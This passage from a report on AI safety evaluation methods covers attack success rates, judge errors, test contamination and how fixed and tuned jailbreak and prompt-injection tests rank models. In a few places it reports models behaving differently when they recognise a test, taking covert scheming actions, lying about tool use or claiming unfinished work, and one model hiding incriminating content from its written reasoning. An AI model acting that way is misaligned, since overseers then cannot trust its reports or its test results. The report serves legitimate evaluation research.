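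Such small probabilities are hard to measure, because estimating a one in 100 million chance by counting would take hundreds of millions of replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate the probability for each query that takes less computation. They tested it on 309 queries in 25 wordings each, using 30% of the 7,725 prompts to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. The second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, so the test shows that the estimates carry over to unseen prompts, but not that they remain reliable over a thousandfold extrapolation.

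### How a fixed set loses its value

Even a good fixed test set becomes less reliable over time, partly because its contents end up in training data. Cuvin and colleagues have published DECEPTICON's tasks, so later models may learn from them. A model that has seen a deceptive page along with the right response may do well on that page without having become more wary of deception. Developers can also make a set less reliable indirectly, by studying models' failures on it and training the next model to avoid them.

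High scores alone can't show whether this has happened. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that it dropped two older prompt-injection sets because nearly all of recent models' scores on them were close to perfect. The card also now identifies which of its alignment tests OpenAI built after training, to help readers judge whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. Replay avoids much of the problem by drawing new conversations each time. However, OpenAI draws them from users who have agreed to let it train on their data, so the same conversations could have been used to train the new model.

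The way people use models also changes. Sheahan and Carroll measured the effect of this by replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Many of the conversations are very short, and 3% of the sample were only a greeting. When Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent ChatGPT conversations, the average forecast error was a factor of 2.44 with the old conversations and 1.75 with the new. This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Replaying them even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the right rate, although no 2023 model did this.

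But the errors behind that average varied widely between kinds of behaviour. For six behaviours involving agents and tools, such as lying about tools or claiming to have completed work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. People in 2023 seldom used chatbots for that kind of work. Dark patterns will probably change too. DECEPTICON's pages were a fair sample of designs meant for people, but once agents do much of the shopping, site owners will have a reason to design pages that mislead agents.

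Finally, the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already affected test results for current models. When OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming, the share of tests in which the model took covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautions that the model may also have become better at noticing tests, in which case part of the improvement would disappear in use.

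Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for mentions of how somebody would grade or monitor it. They found them in 62% of runs on a group of scheming tests and in 76% of runs on tests of whether the model would cheat at tasks. The rate was 0.12% in real conversations and 0.08% in replayed ones, so by this measure, replay rarely prompted the model to reason about being tested.

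These figures cover only what a model writes while reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low count is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than it was for GPT-5.2.

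## What a success rate counts and when two rates can be compared

Suppose researchers in a medical trial report that 65% of patients on a new treatment survived, compared with 40% on the old one, but they followed the first group for two years and the second for three. These rates don't show that the new treatment is better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses an example like this to argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates make a similar mistake.

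They treat an ASR as an estimate. The quantity it estimates, $\alpha$, is the probability of success under a threat model, which they define as having three parts:

- success criteria, which settle what kinds of response count as a failure by the target
- a distribution of goals, which describes what attackers want and how often they want it
- conditions, such as what the attacker knows, may change and may spend

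A test uses a judge to approximate the success criteria and a list of prompts to approximate the distribution of goals, and either approximation can be poor.

Two rates can be meaningfully compared if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and each rate is a sound estimate of its own quantity (*measurement validity*). Comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year one fails the first requirement. A confidence interval establishes neither, because it covers only sampling error. A precise definition of failure isn't enough either. A tester could define failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

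The requirements don't apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure.

### One attempt or 392

Because an ASR usually counts goals achieved, not individual attacks, a tester can raise it by allowing more attempts at each goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear case of an unequal comparison in a paper by Huang and colleagues, who tested two attacks on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues' method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. It had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an older method that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. But for each goal, Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses, eight from each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while GCG got only one response.

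If each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts would be

$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98.$$

The difference between 0.89 and 0.31 doesn't show which attack is better. For a closer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search works.

Another experiment tested whether the settings themselves made the model easier to attack. The success rate for single responses stayed at about 0.2 for nearly all the settings. But when a goal counted as achieved if any of 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random. More random settings lowered the chance of success for many prompts, but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others.

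For example, an evaluation might test ten goals. At a cautious setting, two succeed on every attempt and eight never succeed, so the success rate is 0.20 whether each goal gets one attempt or 49. At a more random setting, two succeed on 80% of attempts and eight on 5%. The success rate is still 0.20 with one attempt per goal, but it rises to about 0.94 with 49.

A new attack therefore needs to beat simply repeating the unaltered prompt. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models, allowing each attack about 50 attempts per prompt but sending the unaltered prompts only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 prompts, unaltered, 50 times each to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. With the model's sampling set to be very random, at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best attack in the earlier study scored 88% on this model,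 and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and repetition is less useful against a model that almost never fails. If a model failed once in 10,000 attempts, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 0.5% of the time.

Readers often can't tell which rate a paper reports. For example, "Top-1" means the per-task-best rate in Chu and colleagues' paper but the best-single-attack rate in another.

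### Harmful prompts that aren't harmful

Another weakness of the 83% is that complying with some of the 160 prompts would do no harm. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. In the original study, models answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts at the first attempt, without any attack, and the study counted these answers as successes.

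Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Complying with one prompt would clearly break the policy, and complying with two others clearly would not. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model *could* do something. The original study had reported a success rate above 0.80 in this category and presented it as a weakness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

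Comparisons between categories need particular care because one category may contain mild questions and another extreme ones. With faithful inputs, the prompts in each category are a fair sample of what users ask. A higher rate then means that the model misbehaves more often on that subject in real use, but it doesn't show that the model would be easier to attack there.

### How judge errors change a rate

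Suppose the prompts are good and each goal gets one attempt. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attempts that really succeed. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. The judge therefore counts a share $\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha$ correctly and adds $\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$ by mistake:

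$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different, even if it is equally accurate on both. In their example, half the attacks on each system succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time, but the expected rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Only one pair of error rates fits each system:

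| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

On system A, the judge misses more successes than it invents, and on system B it does the opposite.

In practice, judges can make more errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Judge errors may also explain why HarmBench's success rates fell when targets wrote longer responses, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless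 but could confuse a judge.

### False successes add up

Allowing more attempts also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a target never fails, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random. With one attempt per goal, the reported success rate would be about 1%. With 392 attempts, it would be 98%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. An automatic judge had flagged every response as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that can send up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a prompt, had the highest success rate. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest.

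This correction is rough because an attack that produces a false success on a goal may produce a real one later. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal before counting a success. If one flagged response in five is a real success, and the judge's mistakes are independent, ten flagged responses will include at least one real success about 89% of the time.

The title refers to four other judges, which did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. They could be wrong less often in an ordinary test, because people labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge.

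### The same responses with a different judge

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They used Garak, an open-source program that runs collections of attacks on a model, to test three models with 25 kinds of attack. They then scored the same responses twice, once with Garak's own judges, which mostly look for particular words or patterns, and once with the language model Grok-4.1.

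Erez and colleagues call a kind of attack unstable if the two sets of verdicts differ on more than 5% of responses, and 22 of the 25 kinds were unstable. That threshold is strict, so the number of severe cases is more informative. The verdicts differed on more than half the responses for six kinds of attack, and on 97% for one of those six.

GPT-5.2 labeled the responses to the 22 unstable kinds to test which judge was more accurate. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 89%, although Garak's judges did better on four of the 22 kinds. GPT-5.2 also makes mistakes. It agreed with a human annotator, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 responses.

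Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported success rate can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge. The rate would shift by the full 33% only if all of Grok-4.1's disagreements with GPT-5.2 moved it in the same direction, and in practice some would cancel out.

### Correcting for the judge

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round to recover the true success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

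$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For system A this gives $(0.46-0.16)/0.60=0.50$, and for system B $(0.60-0.30)/0.60=0.50$, so the false difference disappears.

The error rates have to come from responses that people have labelled. Labelling is expensive, so a tester may want to label responses from one system and use the same error rates for another. But if the tester applies system A's error rates to system B, B's corrected rate is $(0.60-0.16)/0.60\approx0.73$, and the correction widens the false difference between the two systems from 0.14 to 0.23.

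Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in a fixed test of capability, where two models answered the same biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but estimates from two judge models put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. When Fiedler corrected these estimates using the same error rates for both models, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points. A method that used separate labelled answers for each model ranked the two correctly but overstated Gemma's lead, at 14.9 and 13.7 points.

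The denominator, $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A small value is a warning sign, because dividing by it magnifies any error. For Gemma's biology answers, the denominator was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. Fiedler advises testers in this position to weaken their claims rather than look for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

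Giving both models identical questions did not prevent these errors. Faithful tests are also hard to score accurately because the failures they measure are often rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and the judge catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. The judge will report about 109 cases per 100,000, nearly all of them false. If the true rate doubles to 20, the reported rate rises only to about 118. If the same judge counted both the forecast and the outcome, as happens in OpenAI's replays, a forecast of 10 would look almost exactly right even though the outcome was 20. People therefore need to check a sample of the flagged cases.

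### When the wrong component gets the credit

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate can mislead if the system has several parts. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that sets an attacker against a defence placed around a target model. The target holds invented secrets, so the platform can check whether a leak is real. When the defence blocks an attack, the platform still runs the attack on the target to check what would have happened, but does not deliver the response.

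In one run of 30 rounds, the target refused every attack by itself and the defence, a deliberately minimal filter, blocked nothing. The defence still scored a perfect 1.000 because no attack succeeded. Shen and colleagues therefore also report an *attributed defence rate*, which counts only the rounds in which the defence blocked an attack or altered the reply. This rate was 0.000 in that run, and a second run with a different target gave the same two results. For another defence, which blocked all six attacks it faced, the score and the attributed rate were both 1.000.

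The choice of target can completely hide a weak defence. With the same minimal filter, the attacker's success rate was 0.000 against one target and 0.700 against another. Shen and colleagues inferred the target models from request logs because the platform had not recorded them. Most of their results come from single runs. When they ran one pairing three times, the success rates were 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200, so the second run alone might have made the system look secure.

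A tester can measure a defence's contribution by also attacking the target without it, as Anthropic did in its browsing tests. If the attacks are tuned, the attacker should tune them separately for the defended and undefended targets. Otherwise, the defence gets credit for stopping attacks that nobody had adapted to it.

### Equal questions and equal budgets

Fixed inputs give every model the same questions, so the tester can compare two models' responses input by input, and neither model gains from an easier set. Any difference in the rates must come from the models, the software around them, the judge or chance.

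A tuned attack can't put the same questions to every target, because the attacker adapts its questions to each target once it sees their first responses. The tester can only give every target the same goals, attacker and budget. The result shows how far that attacker gets against each target before the budget runs out.

Success rates from differently worded attacks can still be compared, because the attacks can measure how vulnerable two models are to the same kind of attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure for two systems is neither sufficient nor necessary for valid measurement. For example, one system's developers may have trained it on the test questions, and a test for toxic speech in Canada would need different questions in English and French to measure the same thing.

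Giving two targets equal attack budgets is harder than asking them the same questions. Fifteen queries may take more time and money against one target than the other if its replies are much longer. The attacker may also have an advantage against one target, as GPT-Red might against the OpenAI models it had practised on. A weak attacker may not reveal any difference between two strong targets.

The size of the budget can even change which model fails more often. In Jain and colleagues' battles, Opus 4.6 had failed slightly more often than GPT-5.4 after 10 rounds, but less often after 15. These gaps are well within the margin of error, but a larger study could find a real reversal. A model with a few serious weaknesses will look worse in a short test than one with many slight weaknesses, but better in a long test.

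Testing two models on the same inputs can also be unfair. When a tester replays the contest's stored e-mails, a newer model from the same family as the original targets might share the weaknesses those e-mails exploit, while an equally vulnerable model from another company might have different ones.

### What to report

The two kinds of test need different information to be interpretable.

| | Fixed, faithful inputs | Tuned attacks |
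|---|---|---|
| Goals or inputs | Which users and tasks the set represents, and how the tester sampled them | Where the goals came from, and whether the attacker had practised on them |
| Conditions | When the tester froze the set, and whether any model's failures influenced its contents | Which attacker, what it could see and change, and which models it had trained against |
| Attempts | Runs per input, and whether the rate is an average or counts any failure | Budget per goal, the rule for stopping, and the success rate at several budgets |
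| Target | Exact model, settings, tools and safeguards | The same, with separate results for the target without its defence |
| Judge | Success criteria, with TPR and FPR for each target | The same, with TPR and FPR for each kind of attack as well |
| Uncertainty | An interval based on the number of separate situations | An interval based on the number of goals, and the spread between repeated searches |

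The rows on judges follow recommendations by Chouldechova and colleagues and by Fiedler. Fiedler adds that testers should give intervals for the error rates and state whether they used the same labelled responses for several models.

A record of every attempt lets readers recalculate the success rate for one attempt or for 50, or rescore the responses with a better judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough for this.

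## Whether the two kinds of test rank models alike

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which fails less often, and a fixed test might be good enough for that. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares models on a fixed set of attacks and acknowledges that the scores are probably optimistic. The ranking stays the same if tuned attacks raise every model's failure rate by a similar amount, but the fixed test may favour the wrong model if they raise one model's rate far more than another's.

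The two kinds of test could rank models alike or differently. A model that has learned to tell its user's instructions from other text should do better on both. But training against attacks can make a model less helpful with ordinary requests, as self-play sometimes did. More capable models also resisted Panfilov and colleagues' attackers better, but capability did not clearly protect web agents from deceptive pages.

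### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. A pair agrees if the same model does better on both tests, and is reversed if it doesn't. With no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{reversed pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose four models have these failure rates:

| Model | Fixed inputs | Tuned attacks |
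|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
| C | 3% | 70% |
| D | 6% | 50% |

The four models form six pairs. The two kinds of test rank A and B in opposite orders, as they do C and D, but agree on the other four pairs, so the rank correlation is $\tau=(4-2)/6\approx0.33$. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The share of reversed pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$, which is a third in this example.

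Kendall's correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores, so the one-point gap between A and B on fixed inputs counts as much as any other, even though it could easily be due to chance. Four models are also too few to show much, since two unrelated tests would rank them in the same order one time in 24.

### A leaderboard against newly written prompts

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared the rankings of 24 models on an existing leaderboard, aiXamine, with their rankings on newly generated prompts. The correlation between the two safety rankings was −0.016, so about half the pairs of models changed order.

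The leaderboard's safety score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, as the new prompts do. The other two use automatic classifiers to look for harmful language in its output. When Deniz and colleagues kept only the seven refusal tests, the score's correlation with the new prompts rose to 0.670 (95% interval 0.478 to 0.841), which means the two rankings ordered about one pair of models in six differently. The two classifier tests each correlated negatively with the new prompts.

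Two tests can outweigh seven in an average if models score similarly on the seven. Suppose model X scores 99% on every refusal test and 42% on both language tests, while model Y scores 93% and 90%. X's average is 86.3% and Y's is 92.3%, so Y ranks higher even though X refuses more harmful requests. Similarly, the Qwen 3.5 models refused 98% to 99% of the new prompts but scored about 42% on one of the language tests, and they came last on the leaderboard. Deniz and colleagues explain that refusals give the classifiers little text to score, but it is unclear why this would lower the score, since a short refusal contains nothing harmful.

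The lack of agreement depends heavily on these Qwen models. Some of the paper's calculations cover 190 pairs, which is the number for 20 models, but the ranks it prints for all 24 give a similar correlation of about −0.10. Without the five Qwen models, the correlation is about 0.26. Deniz and colleagues also looked at ten models that appear on a second leaderboard, HELM Safety, none of them from the Qwen family. For these ten, scores on the new prompts had a correlation of 0.467 with the full aiXamine average and 0.600 with HELM's overall score. Mixing two traits in one score can therefore erase the agreement, but the size of the effect depends on which models are compared.

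The paper's percentages also need checking. Gemma-3-27B responds safely to 85.5% of the new prompts in one table and 13.5% in another, apparently with the same judge.

Deniz and colleagues call their prompts "dynamic", but they did not tune them to the models under test. A language model wrote the prompts from records of real incidents involving AI, guided by how three small models responded. The final selection favoured prompts on which a further panel of models disagreed. Every model under test then received the same prompts, so the study compares an old fixed set with a new one and shows how well a ranking carries over to fresh prompts of the same kind. The new prompts don't represent ordinary use either, because they are harmful requests chosen to bring out differences between models.

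### The same attack in a different place

Models can rank differently under the same attack depending on where it appears. A model that uses tools reads a description of each tool before choosing one, and later reads the tool's output. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed the same text in either the description or the output in AgentDojo's tasks, keeping the attacker's goal and the judge the same. Of the 78 pairs among the 13 models, 35 changed order (44.9%, with an interval of 39.7% to 52.6%), which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.10.

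Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time when placed in tool outputs and 74.6% when placed in tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Models tended to be more vulnerable in the same position across groups of tasks. When Sakib and colleagues used three of the four groups to predict which position would be worse for a model in the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time.

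The two positions are open to different attackers. A stranger who sends an e-mail can put text in a tool's output, but writing the tool's description usually requires supplying or altering the tool. Each ranking can therefore be correct for its own threat model. An attacker who controls both positions would use whichever works better against each model, and the ranking for that attacker differs from the tool-output ranking in only 15 of the 78 pairs of models.

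A defence that works for tool outputs can also fail for tool descriptions. In a smaller test with three models, repeating the user's request lowered the attack success rate in tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate in tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%.

Some reversals would not matter to a buyer. Testing only tool outputs understated the worse of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points for the median model, compared with 65.8 for Gemini-3-Flash. The study also used mainly one family of attack text and tuned none of it to the targets. Tuned attacks can give inconsistent rankings too. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall failure rate in Jain and colleagues' battles, but it lost most of the battles that were fought over a password.

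### A reversal under a tuned attacker

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) comes closer to the central question, though it compares defences instead of models. Both defences train a model to treat a prompt containing an injection as if the injection were absent. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to write the response it would have given to the clean prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to match the internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that it would have had on the clean prompt just before beginning to respond.

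On the model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against static attacks, and ACT did better against an attacker trained for each defended model.

| Defence on GPT-OSS-20B | Static attacks | Tuned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| ACT | 29.6% | 37.0% |

A developer who ran only the static test would have chosen the defence that the tuned attacker broke more often. However, the two tests differ in more than tuning. The static figures come from a benchmark of classification tasks, and the tuned figures come from AlpacaFarm, where the attacker tries to make the response begin with a particular word. The tuned attacker also had eight attempts per example and needed only one to succeed. Shah and colleagues report that BCT was ahead on the static tests generally, so the change of benchmark may not explain the reversal. But the two figures alone aren't enough to tell how much of it came from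 tuning.

The 57.4% and 37.0% correspond to 62 and 40 of the 108 test examples. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 33 points for the difference, and retraining the attackers could change the difference further.

The study tested four models besides GPT-OSS-20B. On three of them, both defences brought the success rate of static attacks close to zero, so the static test barely distinguished the two defences. The tuned attacker did better against BCT than against the other defence on all three, although neither defence withstood it on Gemma-4-E4B-it. On the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, BCT resisted the tuned attacker better, but the model became much worse at ordinary tasks.

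A defence can keep its advantage when attacks are tuned. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested the same trained models on fixed attack prompts and adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacks generally succeeded more often, but the paper's own defence resisted them better than the rival methods did.

### What happened in image recognition

Several years earlier, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made a much larger comparison in image recognition. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* reports tests of 204 models under 213 conditions. The models sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. Some conditions altered the photographs by adding noise or blur, or by making small adversarial changes to the pixels, chosen to make the model err. Others used new, unaltered photographs, including ImageNetV2, which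 researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's original test set.

A more accurate model usually does better on every set of images, which could make two robustness tests seem to agree. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues defined *effective robustness* as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the original test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new images, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new images that a standard model with the same original accuracy would typically have. For example, if standard models that score 80% on the original test usually score 68% on the new images, a model that scores 80% and 70% has two points of effective robustness.

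Robustness to artificial changes carried over poorly to the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The Pearson correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for adversarial changes. Once a model's ordinary accuracy was known, its resistance to adversarial changes therefore barely helped predict how well it would handle the new photographs.

Models trained against adversarial changes were one exception, because they handled small differences between neighbouring video frames better than their ordinary accuracy predicted. On average, though, they were less accurate on those frames than comparable models without the training. Another exception was an adversarially trained model that had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R, a set of images of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of objects.

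Taori and colleagues also found that a fixed set built from one model's mistakes can make models look further apart than they would on ordinary photographs. ImageNet-A contains photographs that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified. Less accurate models scored close to chance on it, but among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A stored collection of successful attacks on one language model could also exaggerate the differences between models.

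The image results are a reason to test the assumption that robustness carries over, but they can't show whether it holds for language models. An attack on a language model can be an ordinary sentence that also occurs in normal use, so resistance to it might carry over better than resistance to altered pixels.

### The experiment that is missing

Few studies have tested the same language models on both ordinary inputs and tuned attacks, so there is little evidence on whether the two kinds of test rank models alike. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Maple and colleagues gave eight systems 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known attacks. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. These three may have learned to refuse anything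 that looks like an attack, although Maple and colleagues also consider errors in judging the responses and failures to understand the rewritten prompts. They treat safety on plain requests and resistance to attacks as related but separate properties. However, their plain requests do not represent ordinary use, and they did not tune the attacks to each system.

A better experiment would cross the two distinctions, giving every model the same tasks under each combination of conditions. For the e-mail assistant, the attacks would be:

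| | Text a stranger could plausibly send | Any text that works |
|---|---|---|
| Same attacks for every model | Realistic hostile e-mails, written in advance | Stored attack strings |
| Attacks tuned to each model | A search limited to realistic e-mails | A search with no such limit |

A fifth condition would use the same mailboxes with no attack, to measure everyday errors. The tasks, attacker's goals, tools and judge would be the same in every condition. Fixed and tuned attacks would get equal numbers of attempts.

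The researchers would then calculate the rank correlation between each pair of conditions. They would also need to repeat each condition with new tasks and new searches, because a noisy test can rank the same models differently each time it is run. If the tuned test had a correlation of only 0.4 with its own repeat, a correlation of 0.3 with the fixed test would not be evidence of a real difference between the two tests. SSP-Bench's safety rankings were consistent, with an average correlation of about 0.93 between separate runs.

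Differences in capability and refusal rates could distort the comparison. Following Taori and colleagues, the researchers could check whether a model resists attacks better than its performance on ordinary tasks predicts. They should also record how often each model declines to answer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the gap between two models under a tuned attack narrowed once the analysis accounted for refusals.

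The experiment would need many models, because even if two tests were unrelated, $\tau$ would vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 for eight models and 0.15 for 24. The models should also come from many families, since five similar Qwen models had a large effect on SSP-Bench's result.

It would also take a lot of time and computation. At the rate of Jain and colleagues' battles, one set of tuned attacks on 24 targets would take about 830 hours of running time and 880 million tokens, and a repeat would double both.

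## Tuned and fixed conditions in capability evaluation

As in safety testing, a tester using exams or games to measure what models can do can give every model the same questions under the same conditions, or adapt part of the test to particular models. Choosing questions that certain models get wrong lowers those models' scores, and so does training an opponent to beat them. Adapting the prompts, tools or training to help a model perform as well as it can raises its score. If a second model learns to write questions at the limit of the first one's ability, the first model's score can stay near 50% however much either improves.

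### Questions chosen because a model fails them

Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. To make the test harder, the tester keeps only the 500 questions that the first model missed. The first model now scores 0%, while the second is expected to score 50%. A reader who saw only the harder test would think the second model was far better, although the two did equally well on the full set.

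The size of this effect depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. If the second model misses 80% of the questions the first one missed, it scores 20%. If they miss the same questions, both score zero, and the filter has made the test harder without favouring either.

It also depends on whether the first model gives the same answer every time, as assumed in the example. If it instead had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on any attempt, the 500 questions it missed would be no harder than the others, and it would score about 50% on a second try.

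The problem remains when the tester filters with several models. If the tester keeps only the 250 or so questions that two models both missed, those two score 0%, while an equally good third model with independent errors scores 50%.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on 18 language models, all tiny by current standards. It used a filtering method called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on the numbers that one model, the adversary, computes for each test example, then discards the examples that the classifiers usually get right. Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with each of the 18 models in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 on the remaining examples.

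Stronger adversaries generally made the tests harder for all the models. In one dataset, MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. On the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%.

The models' ranking also changed with the choice of adversary. Apart from the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, a model usually dropped several places when the tester had used it as the filter, and never rose. Some of the other changes in rank were probably noise, because a few questions can reorder models that all score between 35% and 45%.

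For a second group of datasets, people wrote questions while watching a model try to answer them. The evidence from these datasets is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two datasets written to defeat it, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues advise testers not to judge a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

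They also found that labellers agreed less often on the examples that remained after strong filtering, based on two datasets in which five people had labelled each example. Some of those examples may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer.

A filter that removes the questions a model answers correctly can make wrong official answers much more common in a test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and the model can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 of those 950 questions and leaves 190. It keeps nearly all of the 50 flawed questions, because a true answer to one of them is marked wrong. The share of flawed questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

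### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that its developers filtered with the leading models of 2024. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions in over a hundred subjects. Before an expert could submit a question, a program tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more versions of o1 if the question had no image. All the models had to fail, except that one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The program logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

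The launch scores were very low. The table covers only the questions without images, so that every model answered the same ones.

| Model | Part of the filter? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | No | 13.4% |

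The models in the filter scored above zero mainly because their answers vary between attempts. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly by design and warn that small changes near zero mean little.

The filter seems to have distorted the ranking less than the 1,000-question example might suggest. Grok 2 was not used in the filter, yet it scored lower than three of the models that were, so models of that generation apparently missed many of the same questions. The filter might explain why o1 scored below DeepSeek-R1, but a gap of 0.7 points on roughly 2,150 questions could also be due to chance.

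The filter matters more when readers use the scores to judge academic knowledge in general. More than four in five attempts failed to produce a question that stumped the models, and the exam leaves those questions out. GPT-4o's score of 2.3% therefore does not mean that it could answer only 2.3% of the difficult questions an expert might think of.

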